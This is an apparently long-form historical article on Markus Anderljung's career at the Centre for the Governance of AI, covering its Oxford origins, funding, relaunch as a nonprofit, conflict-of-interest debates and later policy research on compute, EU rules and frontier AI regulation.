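# Markus Anderljung and the building of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)

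## The Oxford research group and Anderljung's job in it, 2016 to 2020

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit that researches how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence, and trains people to work on that question. It began as an academic group around the political scientist Allan Dafoe, first at Yale and then at the University of Oxford, where it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) until 2021. Markus Anderljung joined the Oxford group in 2018 as a project manager. He later helped move it out of the university and then led its policy research.

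### The institute and the field

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and he directed it until Oxford closed it in April 2024. The institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) lists four areas of research: macrostrategy, the search for the considerations that matter most to the long-run future; AI safety, the computer science of building safer systems; the risks from dangerous pathogens; and AI strategy, the study of how geopolitics and governance structures would affect the development of advanced AI. Dafoe's work fell under AI strategy.

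Much of the early interest in that work came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good. Many of its members had concluded that the far future matters enormously and that AI was one of the few ways people alive now could influence it. Ben Garfinkel, an early recruit who later became GovAI's director, looked back on this period with Anderljung in *Fireside Chat*, a 2020 conversation. By their account, around 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo had just come out, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had drawn attention to the dangers of advanced AI, and hardly anyone was working on its long-term governance. Dafoe was looking for research assistants, and Garfinkel got in through what he called "a fairly non-competitive process".

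In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) also defined the field as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI. He presented it alongside AI safety, whose researchers ask how to build the systems, while governance researchers ask about the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them. In 2020, Anderljung defined AI governance more bluntly as "everything required to make AI go well that isn't technical AI safety."

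Dafoe studied war before he took up this work. His research at Yale, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, dealt with peace between great powers, the causes of peace among liberal states, and reputation and honour as motives for fighting.

### One group, several founding dates

By GovAI's own account, Dafoe's Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale began in 2016. The group had ties to Oxford almost from the start. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, recommended two gifts to Yale totalling $299,320 for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. The money was to pay for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as Dafoe's salary and relocation, since he would spend part of the following year at FHI in Oxford.

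Dafoe's AI work at Yale and at Oxford involved some of the same people. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* lists a December working paper by Bostrom, Dafoe (then an assistant professor at Yale) and Carrick Flynn, an FHI project manager. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a student in Dafoe's Yale seminar on the subject thanked Flynn, Jade Leung, Matthijs Maas, Baobao Zhang and Remco Zwetsloot, all of whom also appear in the Oxford group's report on its work that year. The host of a 2017 conference in Boston introduced Dafoe as a Yale professor helping to build a group at FHI under the short-lived name "AI Politics and Policy Group".

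The group got its lasting name at the end of 2017. In its update on that quarter, the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors, and said it was always interested in hiring researchers and administrators.

The Program became the Centre during 2018, though both names were in use for a time. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) still introduced Dafoe as director of the Governance of AI Program. Dafoe put "Centre for the Governance of AI" on the title page of his research agenda, dated 27 August 2018, but on the next page thanked people affiliated with the "Governance of AI Program". In its annual report for 2018, GovAI said the new name was meant to signal how much it had grown and planned to grow. It remained part of FHI, under Dafoe.

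The founding year is 2016 if a writer counts from the Yale group, 2017 from the Oxford programme, 2018 from the Centre under its present name, and 2021 from the independent nonprofit. GovAI uses 2018, as does the entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* on the effective altruism movement's forum. GovAI names Dafoe as founder, and on its current staff page it also credits Leung with having "helped to co-found and lead" it. Anderljung arrived after both the Yale group and the Oxford programme existed, and GovAI does not count him as a founder.

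### What Dafoe's agenda set out to do

The research programme was also largely written when Anderljung arrived. Dafoe had drafted the agenda by July 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018. He thanked some forty people at the front, including Leung and Garfinkel but not Anderljung.

The agenda groups questions for people entering the field into three clusters. The technical landscape covers what AI may become able to do, how to measure and forecast its progress, and what AI safety requires. AI politics covers conflicts of interest among firms, governments, publics and researchers over issues such as job losses, surveillance and arms races between states. AI ideal governance concerns the arrangements people would choose if they were free to, and so covers values, institutions and positive visions of the future.

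Dafoe restricted the document to extreme risks and gave his reasons. Such risks often need attention earlier than opportunities do, markets are less likely to deal with them, and his intended readers were scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already put extreme stakes first. He named four routes to catastrophe:

- new tools of surveillance and manipulation could make totalitarian rule durable
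- AI could tempt a great power into a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until nobody controlled it
- developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, a danger he thought much greater if they were racing each other
- competition could force everyone to trade away what they care about, a little at a time, to keep up

In all of these risks, he says, the people who cause the harm do not bear most of it, and the harm crosses borders and generations. Good institutions could greatly reduce the risks.

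Dafoe deliberately did not rank the questions in his agenda. He wrote that he could advise an individual on what to work on, but that the community as a whole had a vast range of work to do, and people should specialise according to their interests and comparative advantage. This matters for running the group, because a group that adopts such an agenda still has to find people and match them to questions.

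### Money that depended on hiring

In July 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to its *Future of Humanity Institute* grant page. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Only £6 million was committed up front, with further funds earmarked for recruiting staff. The money was for the whole of FHI, but Good Ventures, the foundation that gave it with Open Philanthropy, listed keeping and attracting talent for the Governance of AI program among the grant's largest purposes.

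The group had smaller grants of its own. In 2018, according to GovAI, it received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It also worked with Zhang on a second grant, worth $250,000, from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. In May 2020 it received $450,000 for general support through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a US charity that assists university research groups. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* grant page, this money was for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. That fits with GovAI's report for 2020, in which the group welcomed the political scientists Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart as visiting senior research fellows. Dafoe thanked the funders in each annual report but didn't mention who had worked on the applications, so it is unclear whether Anderljung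 helped raise the money.

### Why he came as a manager

Anderljung had taken his bachelor's and master's degrees at Cambridge, in natural sciences and the history and philosophy of science, with a particular interest in evidence-based policy. He had also run the Cambridge chapter of Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group, for a year. After graduating in 2016 he moved back to Sweden and worked as a management consultant at EY in Stockholm, then ran Effective Altruism Sweden for about a year. (He remembers the consulting as lasting "a few years", but a 2016 graduation and a 2018 start at GovAI leave room for two at the very most.)

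When Anderljung looked for work outside Sweden, he asked himself what he could offer that others could not. His answer was "I'm a management consultant who understands the research". He applied to several organisations that might need someone for operations and recruitment, including GovAI. By his own account, he saw AI governance as one of a range of areas that seemed useful, and had not decided that it was the most important problem.

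In the 2018 annual report, Dafoe wrote that he hoped the group's "recently added 1.5 FTE Project Manager capacity", shared between Leung and Anderljung, would enable it to grow. FTE stands for full-time equivalent, so the two together did the work of one and a half full-time managers. Dafoe did not give the split. The half post was probably Leung's, since she was also writing a doctoral thesis, which she finished in 2019, but this is my guess.

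One and a half managers was a lot for a core of five full-time researchers, and makes sense only as preparation for a bigger group. The type of post was not new, since Flynn had been a project manager at FHI in 2016.

### What the job consisted of

In September 2020 Anderljung listed what he put his time into: recruitment, research management, policy engagement and operations.

Recruitment was a large share of Anderljung's work. In his opening letters to the 2019 and 2020 annual reports, Dafoe invited would-be researchers, collaborators and visitors to write to Anderljung. In autumn 2020, Anderljung publicly answered questions about a second project manager's post at GovAI, research posts at three levels of seniority across FHI, and the next round of the GovAI Fellowship, a three-month research stay the group had started in 2019. Research posts at FHI lasted two years, and the institute could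 extend them if the researcher was a good fit and funding allowed. At that point, Anderljung hoped for a team of a dozen researchers within a few years and expected them to be in Oxford.

As a manager of research, Anderljung helped with projects that other people led. When he listed the projects he had been most involved in, he named someone else as the leader of nearly all of them. He credited Zhang with surveys of the public and of machine learning researchers, Aaron Tucker with a study of what happens when AI systems need less data, and Carolyn Ashurst and Carina Prunkl with work on a conference's new rule that authors discuss the social impact of their papers. He co-authored some of this work. He also believed that a great deal of important research goes undone because nobody finds it interesting enough, a natural concern for a manager in a group whose agenda let people follow their interests.

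Policy engagement was the least settled of the four. On its *About us* page in early 2019, GovAI promised to advise decision makers and said its researchers had spoken at events involving the German foreign office, the European Commission, the House of Lords and the US Congress. Anderljung helped with a submission to the European Commission in 2020. He wanted GovAI to have, within a few years, at least a somewhat solid answer for a company that asked what its publication norms should be or how to hold itself to its own principles, but said he did not think it had one yet.

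Operations is the most clearly documented of Anderljung's duties. His page on Oxford Talks, the university's events calendar, lists him as the organiser of four Governance of AI seminars between 14 May and 17 June 2019, three of which he also hosted. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, gave two of them, on technological change and on the dangers of pursuing military superiority through technology. Michael Horowitz spoke on autonomous weapons and Bruce Schneier on computer security. FHI had its own operations team, which worked with the group on hiring, so Anderljung probably left much of the routine administration to that team. In 2020 he argued that people should stop using "operations" to mean "not-research", because the word lumps together very different skills and probably leads others to undervalue them.

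### Project manager, head of operations, deputy director

When Anderljung shared the 2018 annual report online, he signed as "GovAI Head of Operations & Policy Engagement", but in the letter he pasted underneath, Dafoe counted him as a project manager. Leung had a matching title, Head of Research and Partnerships, so the two "Head" titles seem to describe how the two project managers divided the work. In 2020 Anderljung called himself a project manager, with operations and policy engagement still among his duties. Leung left that year, and Alexis Carlier joined as a project manager.

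Anderljung's time as Deputy Director is harder to date. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow, lists the role as a past position in *Markus Anderljung*, as do Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung* and the podcast 80,000 Hours, but none of them gives a year.

Anderljung became deputy director between the autumn of 2020 and the autumn of 2021, most likely in 2021, the year the group left Oxford, if a business directory is right about when his policy role began. He was still a project manager in September 2020. GovAI's report for that year describes changes in its management team without mentioning a deputy director, and when he shared it, in *Centre for the Governance of AI 2020 Annual Report*, he called himself only an employee of FHI and GovAI. CNAS (2023) announced him as GovAI's Head of Policy on 1 March 2023. The directory profile,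 The Org's *Markus Anderljung*, is much weaker evidence. It dates the start of his policy role to November 2021 and puts the deputy directorship at FHI.

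## How GovAI left Oxford and became a nonprofit

### Dafoe's job at DeepMind

GovAI left Oxford because its director, Dafoe, was about to take a senior role at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In its announcement in summer 2021, GovAI wrote that the university would not let him hold both posts, and that the group could remain an Oxford research centre only if he did. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) give the same reason in *July 2021*, a report on grants from the effective altruist Long-Term Future Fund.

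The university's rule still left some choice. Dafoe could have turned DeepMind down, or the researchers could have stayed at FHI without a centre of their own. Some did stay, and as GovAI was leaving, FHI's remaining AI governance researchers were forming a group under Garfinkel.

GovAI said it preferred a nonprofit because it expected much less administration and more room for new activities, and because most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. It also said it had considered setting up a nonprofit before. GovAI had to move anyway, so it had reason to describe the change favorably, but its grant application included specific plans. It wanted to hold conferences, give scholarships and prizes, and perhaps make grants and host other people's projects. Its model was the Forethought Foundation, which had done similar work for academic research on global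 priorities.

### From June to October 2021

The announcement dates from June 2021, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on GovAI. The new organisation then had a placeholder website and a mailing list but was still forming a board and raising money. Dafoe was to stay on as co-leader. GovAI expected that, if the university approved, five people from FHI would be prominently involved: Garfinkel, Carlier, the philosopher Toby Ord, Toby Shevlane and Anne le Roux.

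The announcement also includes the sentence "I will help set up the organisation over the coming months." The forum credits the post to GovAI, but the "I" is almost certainly Anderljung. The post names Dafoe and the five others but not him, and the application to the Long-Term Future Fund asked for three months of his salary "as he sets up the nonprofit". He also wrote GovAI's two replies to questions under the post, since both appear in his forum history, *All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies*.

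GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit on 28 October 2021 and published a longer post on the forum the next day. By then Dafoe was no longer going to co-lead it. Garfinkel ran the organisation as Acting Director. Dafoe became President, advising and working on research projects while heading DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team. Anderljung was now Head of Policy and a Research Fellow.

GovAI also had an advisory board of five: Dafoe, Ord, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

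The new organisation kept its offices in Oxford, in the same building as FHI. Garfinkel ran it while he was still a research fellow at FHI and head of the AI governance team there.

### Who did the work

Garfinkel described the move in GovAI's annual report for 2021, which came out on 5 January 2022. Managing it had been the group's main priority for the year, he wrote in GovAI's opening letter, and he listed what it had got done over several months:

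- completed the departure from Oxford
- arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, to act as its sponsor
- revised the organisation chart and management structures
- made a new website and new branding
- raised $3.8 million for the coming years

He wrote that "we" had done all this "through the hard work, particularly, of" Anderljung, Carlier and le Roux, whom he identified as the heads of policy, strategy and operations. He did not say which of them did what. The letter is good evidence that Anderljung was one of the three people who did most to carry out the move, but it doesn't show that he negotiated the exit or raised the $3.8 million.

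According to Bergal and colleagues, the grant application included the salary of only one existing staff member, Anderljung, along with legal and other expenses and pay for the nonprofit's first two hires. So, at least formally, setting up the organisation was his job for three months. It was a natural extension of the operations and recruitment work he had been doing at Oxford.

### The money

The group asked for $257,000 to get started. Another funder covered $80,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund paid the remaining $177,000.

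Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant, guessed that GovAI had done most of its good by training people who then did useful work there or elsewhere. She suspected that its academic ties had helped it recruit some of them. Leaving Oxford could therefore make it harder to recruit such people, and Bergal and colleagues mentioned that GovAI might lose prestige. She hoped that its reputation and connections would make up for any lost prestige, especially since affiliated researchers would still be at FHI.

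Most of the $3.8 million probably came from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists a $2.5 million grant for building the field, dated December 2021. Together with the $450,000 from 2020, that is close to the "nearly $3 million" GovAI had received from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the forum's entry. The entry also lists over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. If the $3.8 million includes these grants and the one from the Long-Term Future Fund, only about half a million dollars is left for the other two donors Garfinkel thanked, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and a donor who gave through the organisation Effective Giving.

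That last donor wanted to be anonymous. When a reader asked about it, GovAI removed the name from its report and replied that the donor was a nonprofit funded from outside the AI industry.

### Out of the university, but not yet independent

When GovAI relaunched, it had left the university but was not yet a registered charity. It relied on a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds money and employs staff for an unregistered project. Donors give to the sponsor, whose trustees are legally responsible for what the project does.

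At Oxford, GovAI had received money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but that arrangement only helped a university group get funds. The new sponsor replaced the university as the body in charge.

In its relaunch post, GovAI called the sponsorship temporary. The sponsoring charity later took the name Effective Ventures (EV), with the Centre for Effective Altruism as one of its projects. On a governance page from this period, GovAI said it operated separately from the other projects but was "under the authority of the EV Board of Trustees" until it could register as a charity.

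The arrangement lasted for years. A $116,000 grant from Tallinn for GovAI still went to the Effective Ventures Foundation in the first half of 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. By January 2024 the sponsor was breaking up. Nathan (2024) announced in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that even the Centre for Effective Altruism was leaving to set up its own legal entities.

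GovAI is now a US 501(c)(3) charity with a British subsidiary, GovAI UK, a company limited by guarantee. GovAI gives both registration numbers but not the dates. The UK registrar issues numbers roughly in order, so GovAI UK, number 15883729, probably registered around the middle of 2024. The American charity is harder to date, but GovAI is very unlikely to have finished the process before the 2023 grant.

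This explains much of the disagreement over when GovAI became independent. Leaving Oxford took a few months, but becoming legally independent took about three years. The forum's entry gives June 2021, when GovAI announced the plan. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki page, gives September 2021, about a month before the relaunch. Some secondary accounts give 2023, which is two years too late for the departure from Oxford and probably slightly too early for registration. GovAI itself combines the two events in its short history, writing that it left in 2021 "in order to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit".

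### Could it study the regulation of AI companies?

In a comment on the June announcement, a forum user called ofer asked whether GovAI would keep working on regulation. Dafoe was still expected to co-lead the nonprofit while working for DeepMind. Because new rules for AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price, ofer saw a severe conflict of interest in any work on regulation that GovAI did or avoided. The user quoted questions from GovAI's research agenda about when the state should step in and what legal tools it has to control AI companies or close them, and asked how a DeepMind employee would influence that work.

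Ofer wrongly claimed as part of the argument that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximise its share price, then struck out "legally" an hour and a half later and withdrew the whole claim in January 2022. The objection does not depend on that claim, because someone who works for a company has reasons to go easy on it whatever the law requires of its directors.

Anderljung agreed that the issue mattered and said GovAI had not yet decided how to handle it. GovAI would continue to study regulation. In his view, most of its policy work so far had been cautious and had seldom argued for more or less regulation. He listed some measures that GovAI was likely to adopt. It wanted a board without a majority from any one of industry, policy or academia, and it hoped to announce other leaders besides Dafoe. Anyone with a clear conflict of interest over a job candidate or a piece of research, such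 as a ranking of how responsibly AI labs behave, would stay out of the decision. He also expected most of the people who worked with GovAI to be employed elsewhere and not closely managed by it.

Recusal works well when the conflict is obvious and someone can stay out of a specific decision, as with the ranking. It does much less about research that nobody proposes. Ofer had asked what GovAI might avoid doing, and a record of seldom taking sides on regulation doesn't settle that, because a group protecting a company might have the same record. I think Garfinkel becoming sole leader did more to meet the objection than any of the measures on the list. Nothing in the exchange shows that ofer's question led to this change, and the grant application had already named Garfinkel as a co-leader.

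After the relaunch, Anderljung returned to the thread with a link to GovAI's written policy and asked ofer in particular for comments. Ofer welcomed it but questioned the statement that GovAI did "not currently accept funding from private companies". Ofer asked whether "private" covered companies listed on a stock exchange, and argued for a lasting ban because even the hope of future funding could create a conflict of interest.

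The later version of the policy rules out donations from "for-profit organisations", which removes the first doubt, but the rule still applies only "currently". GovAI also promised to refuse any donation it believed might compromise its independence or accuracy, which leaves the judgement to the people who would benefit from the money.

In the policy, GovAI went further on decisions than Anderljung had in his reply. It asked staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict to stay out of a decision, and those with a strong conflict not to give opinions on it either. GovAI did not say who would judge how strong a conflict was. Nobody in the thread raised the group's reliance on a single philanthropic funder, though GovAI acknowledged in the policy that most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy.

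### The board, then and now

While Effective Ventures was the sponsor, the advisory board had no legal power. GovAI promised to follow the board's recommendations, "although they are not yet binding". Garfinkel had the final say within the organisation, and the sponsor's trustees had authority over him. Dafoe, a DeepMind employee, chaired the advisory board, which was meant to become GovAI's board of trustees.

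GovAI's *Team* page now lists four directors, and Dafoe is not among them. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Toner, who runs a policy research centre, remain from the original five. The other two are Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge. This roughly fits the mixed board Anderljung had described, and none of the four is listed as working for an AI developer.

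Dafoe and three other people at Google DeepMind are now GovAI affiliates, but no one from the company is on GovAI's board.

### What staying would have meant

Building a larger group at FHI would have been difficult. By the end of 2021 it was under a hiring freeze, and the university had apparently stopped it from raising money. FHI also cancelled its summer research programme that year, as Bergal and colleagues noted when explaining a different grant. In the same months GovAI raised its $3.8 million and advertised for research fellows and a chief of staff. Garfinkel wrote in January 2022 that leaving Oxford had given the group more flexibility in hiring and fundraising, a stronger claim than the "lower administrative overhead" cited in the June announcement.

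Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* attributes the closure to administrative disagreements and controversies over the institute's research direction and affiliations, and elsewhere to a 2023 controversy about Bostrom, who had apologised for an offensive email from the 1990s. The timeline is a wiki page, which is weak evidence for why a university closed an institute, but on either account GovAI would have been caught up in a dispute that had little to do with its own work if it had stayed.

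The closure also ended one of the hopes behind the Long-Term Future Fund's grant, that GovAI would keep some academic standing through colleagues at FHI. Had GovAI stayed, it would have needed a new host by 2024 at the latest. It might have found one at Oxford, which now has another group in the field, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. But it would have had to search for one after several years in which its host could hardly hire.

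## From open questions to policy recommendations

Leaving Oxford gave GovAI more freedom to hire and raise money, but it still needed advice to give governments and companies. Anderljung had admitted in 2020 that GovAI had no solid advice for companies yet, and hoped it would build narrower expertise over time.

Garfinkel was more worried about the field's basic arguments. Looking back on the field with Anderljung, he complained that much of the case for working on AI rested on short blog posts, and suggested that some researchers might do better to drop their specific projects and work on those arguments. By contrast, Anderljung wanted new colleagues that September who could design institutions, and others who could turn research into proposals, for instance on which AI policy to push for in the EU or how to set up a system for monitoring computing power.

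### Advice before there was a policy team

GovAI gave some policy advice in 2020, when it responded to the European Commission's White Paper on the AI laws it planned. Stefan Torges led the response, and Anderljung was the other named author. According to GovAI, they concentrated on the Commission's proposed "ecosystem of trust", meaning its plans for regulation, and on related international efforts.

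The second piece of advice was for researchers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had begun to require a statement on the possible social effects of each paper, and few authors had ever written one. Carolyn Ashurst, Anderljung and five colleagues wrote a guide to writing them. It drew over 14,000 views, more than the roughly 12,000 abstracts the conference received that year, though this doesn't show that the statements were any good. For 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors could answer that they had not discussed negative effects.

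Anderljung also worked on a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, which Baobao Zhang led. Governments can use surveys to learn what the people they hope to regulate or attract think, although the results aren't recommendations in themselves. GovAI's list of Anderljung's publications includes three based on surveys of AI researchers, covering forecasts of AI progress, views on ethics and governance, and the countries researchers might move to. The last is directly relevant to immigration policy, which Anderljung later named as an area where his team might check other people's recommendations.

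### A list of questions for other people

On 3 June 2021, the month GovAI announced it was leaving Oxford, Anderljung and Carlier published a list of eighteen research ideas from people at the group. They explained in a covering post that junior researchers often wonder what to work on. They made no strong claim that any of the ideas was a top priority, and said each represented only the views of the person who wrote it.

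Dafoe's 2018 agenda had mapped the whole field. The 2021 ideas were each small enough for one person to make headway on in a few months or over a PhD. They ranged from the influence of American nuclear strategists to the effects of mind-reading technology, and Anderljung wrote or co-wrote about half of them.

His entries on computing power, or "compute", came closest to policy. In *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, Anderljung and Carlier (2021) set out the argument that advanced AI was likely to need massive amounts of compute, and that compute is easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. Computers take up space and use energy, so they are easier to detect, and only a few companies make the most important parts. Anderljung then asked what chip makers and cloud companies should do about it. They might check who their customers are, as banks do, and track how much compute each one has.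 Shahar Avin, another researcher, had suggested a sliding scale, with more checks for anyone with access to more compute.

Anderljung guessed that regulators should begin with small, clear cases and extend the rules as they learned more. He also warned that the companies might resist later rules, that heavy regulation could slow AI development in the country that adopted it, and that monitoring raised privacy concerns. A provider that enforced strict terms might also lose customers to a less strict one.

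At least one of these questions became a proposal. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim wrote a paper on customer checks for compute providers, and according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), the US government was by then exploring such checks. This doesn't show that the idea was Anderljung's, since his own entry referred readers to Avin, Miles Brundage and Saif Khan, who were already working on compute.

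### Would European rules spread?

The question that Anderljung followed furthest was whether the EU's AI rules would take effect outside the EU. In September 2020, someone asked him which AI policy to push for there, and how the EU could have a positive effect compared with the US. He said he wasn't quite sure, but that finding out seemed important. He then explained the "Brussels Effect", an idea he took from Anu Bradford's book of that name:

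1. The EU is a large market that cannot move elsewhere, so companies will accept strict rules to stay in it.
2. The EU tends to regulate more strictly than other governments.
3. When making separate versions of a product isn't worthwhile, companies follow the EU's rules everywhere.
4. Those companies then have a reason to push for similar rules in other countries, whose legislators may be tempted to copy them anyway.

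Anderljung gave data protection and food safety as past examples. This argument implied that the EU was much more likely than the US to decide which laws AI companies had to follow. But he saw several ways the effect might fail for AI, and wanted someone to study them. One reader replied that they had started a very similar proposal for a post at FHI but missed the deadline. Anderljung suggested the GovAI Fellowship and offered to look at a draft.

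By June 2021 he was studying the question for Europe with Charlotte Siegmann and others. His entry in the list was about the "California Effect", the same process starting from a US state. California's strict car standards had spread across the country because one compliant model was cheaper to make than two. He asked whether California would act early and strictly enough, whether it could enforce its rules, and whether companies could sell a second version elsewhere. Rules might also drive some of their targets, such as cloud computing facilities, out of the state.

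Siegmann and Anderljung published *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. They tentatively concluded that parts of the proposed EU AI Act would probably spread both through companies changing what they sold abroad and through governments copying the law. It is unclear whether Siegmann worked for GovAI. Anderljung gave no affiliation for her in 2021, and GovAI's current team page does not list her among its staff or affiliates.

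Anderljung later helped draft the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI with systemic risk, serving as a vice-chair, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The code explains how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. If he and Siegmann were right about the reach of EU rules, the code's details matter well beyond Europe. California has since made rules too, and for 2026 GovAI planned research on how AI companies could comply with new requirements there, in New York and in the EU.

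### At the Cabinet Office

Anderljung also advised the British government directly, on secondment to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments. According to his CNAS biography, he was a Senior AI Policy Specialist there and advised on how the country should regulate AI. His biographies don't give the dates of the secondment or his recommendations. He was most likely there in the first half of 2022, because he was setting up the nonprofit until October 2021 and by August 2022 was leading a new team from the San Francisco Bay Area.

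If that date is right, he started GovAI's Policy Team within months of working in government. He didn't mention the Cabinet Office when he announced the team, so we can only guess how much that experience shaped it. GovAI later used secondments regularly. It lent staff to the UK's science and technology department in 2023, and to both that department and the OECD in 2025.

Anderljung came back to British regulation in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which he wrote with Oliver Ritchie and Tom Rachman. They traced how the UK's AI policy developed and proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI development.

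### The Policy Team and its three bets

Anderljung had been Head of Policy since the relaunch in October 2021, but he did not announce the Policy Team until August 2022. In the announcement on its website, GovAI gave a reason much like his complaint in 2020, that the field needed "more rigorous work" on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. The team would write mainly for AI companies and for the governments of the US, the UK and the EU.

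Anderljung led the team of three. Jonas Schuett specialised in corporate governance and Heim in compute governance. This fitted what Anderljung had said two years earlier, that effective altruists undervalued specialists and that people do most of their good in a job after the first year.

The team planned to focus on a few "bets" at a time, starting with three. On compute governance, it would ask whether compute was especially useful to control, and whether governments could use it to monitor what AI systems can do, restrict access to them, or identify risky ones for closer scrutiny. On corporate governance, it would study the internal rules of leading AI companies, including what they could learn from risk management in other industries, how a board should oversee managers, and how to design an ethics board. On AI regulation, it would look for laws that governments could pass now and would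 still help with more advanced systems. One question was whether to regulate foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products.

Anderljung also listed six ways of developing policy:

- start from a desirable outcome, such as effective international treaties on AI, and work back to what would make it more likely
- choose a possible event, such as US government spending on AI at the scale of the Apollo programme, and ask what to do now to prepare for it
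- define and assess an intermediate goal, such as getting outside experts to examine the most powerful models without spreading what those models can do
- take a tool of governance, such as compute, and work out what people can and should do with it
- evaluate recommendations that others have already made, such as letting more skilled migrants into the US and UK
- advise on a decision that someone is about to make, such as the design of a US national resource for AI research

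Working back from a treaty keeps the aim in view but can produce advice that nobody is in a position to use. Advising on a decision in progress can lose sight of the aim, because officials have already chosen the question. Anderljung didn't choose between them, and said the team would see which approaches and bets were most fruitful and adjust.

Anderljung expected to spend some time advising and advocating but to "lean heavily on other actors for that". He gave no reason, but this was consistent with his telling a critic in 2021, during the dispute over GovAI's ties to DeepMind, that most of the centre's policy work was cautious.

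In 2023 governments took a sudden interest in AI, and GovAI sent memos to British officials, while Garfinkel and Anderljung met policymakers in Washington. Anderljung also co-wrote opinion articles for Lawfare and Foreign Affairs. GovAI's undated job advert *Policy Team Project Manager*, from after the UK's AI safety summit that November, lists organising breakfasts for British policymakers among the duties. Most of this was advice rather than campaigning, but GovAI was engaging with policymakers more directly than the 2022 plan had suggested.

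### What the bets produced

The regulation bet led to a 2023 paper on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Anderljung was the first of its 24 authors, including Schuett, Leung, Trager and Barnhart, and many of the others worked outside GovAI. *Frontier AI Regulation* identified three difficulties for regulators: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and it is hard to stop those abilities from spreading. It therefore argued that industry self-regulation was only a first step, and that governments would have to set standards and ensure that companies met them. The options it considered included giving supervisors enforcement powers and requiring a licence for frontier models.

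Witnesses cited the paper in testimony to both houses of the US Congress. That is good evidence that it reached people near lawmakers, though it doesn't show that it changed any law.

Schuett was the first author of the main corporate governance paper, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), and Anderljung, Heim and Garfinkel were among his six co-authors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. They asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with fifty statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Some measures had the support of 98% of respondents, including red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Anderljung had lacked this kind of answer in 2020 for a company that asked how to behave. But the experts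 could support every measure without having to say which ones they would give up if a company could adopt only a few.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with Girish Sastry as first author and Anderljung as a co-author, found that governing compute could be an effective way to reach AI policy goals but could also create new risks. The paper further developed the case Anderljung had made in 2021.

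Outside scrutiny of models appeared as an example in the 2022 announcement. Anderljung was first author of a 2023 paper on it, and by the time of the job advert GovAI listed it as a fourth focus alongside the original three. He also co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about third parties verifying what developers claim about safety and security.

According to one website, Anderljung later compiled a second list of research questions with a colleague, Moritz von Knebel. *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)* has 78 entries, on subjects including shareholder activism and the nationalisation of AI.

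### From Head of Policy to Principal Researcher

Anderljung was Head of Policy until at least the end of 2023. He then became Director of Policy and Research, probably after May 2024, since the staff list from that month still included overseeing GovAI's research among Garfinkel's duties. By early 2026, Garfinkel no longer had that duty, and Anderljung led both research and advisory work. Anderljung also sat on the board of GovAI's British subsidiary.

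GovAI's current team page lists Anderljung as Principal Researcher and John Halstead as Director of Research. Halstead has a doctorate in political philosophy and studies AI misuse and the use of cost-benefit analysis in AI policy. GovAI gave him a more permanent post as a Research Fellow in 2025, and by early 2026 he was leading a team.

GovAI's report on 2025, written at the start of 2026, still gives Anderljung his older title, so the change came later that year. GovAI has given no reason for it. The new title suggests more time for his own research and less for management, but it doesn't show whose idea that was.

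### What remains of the three bets

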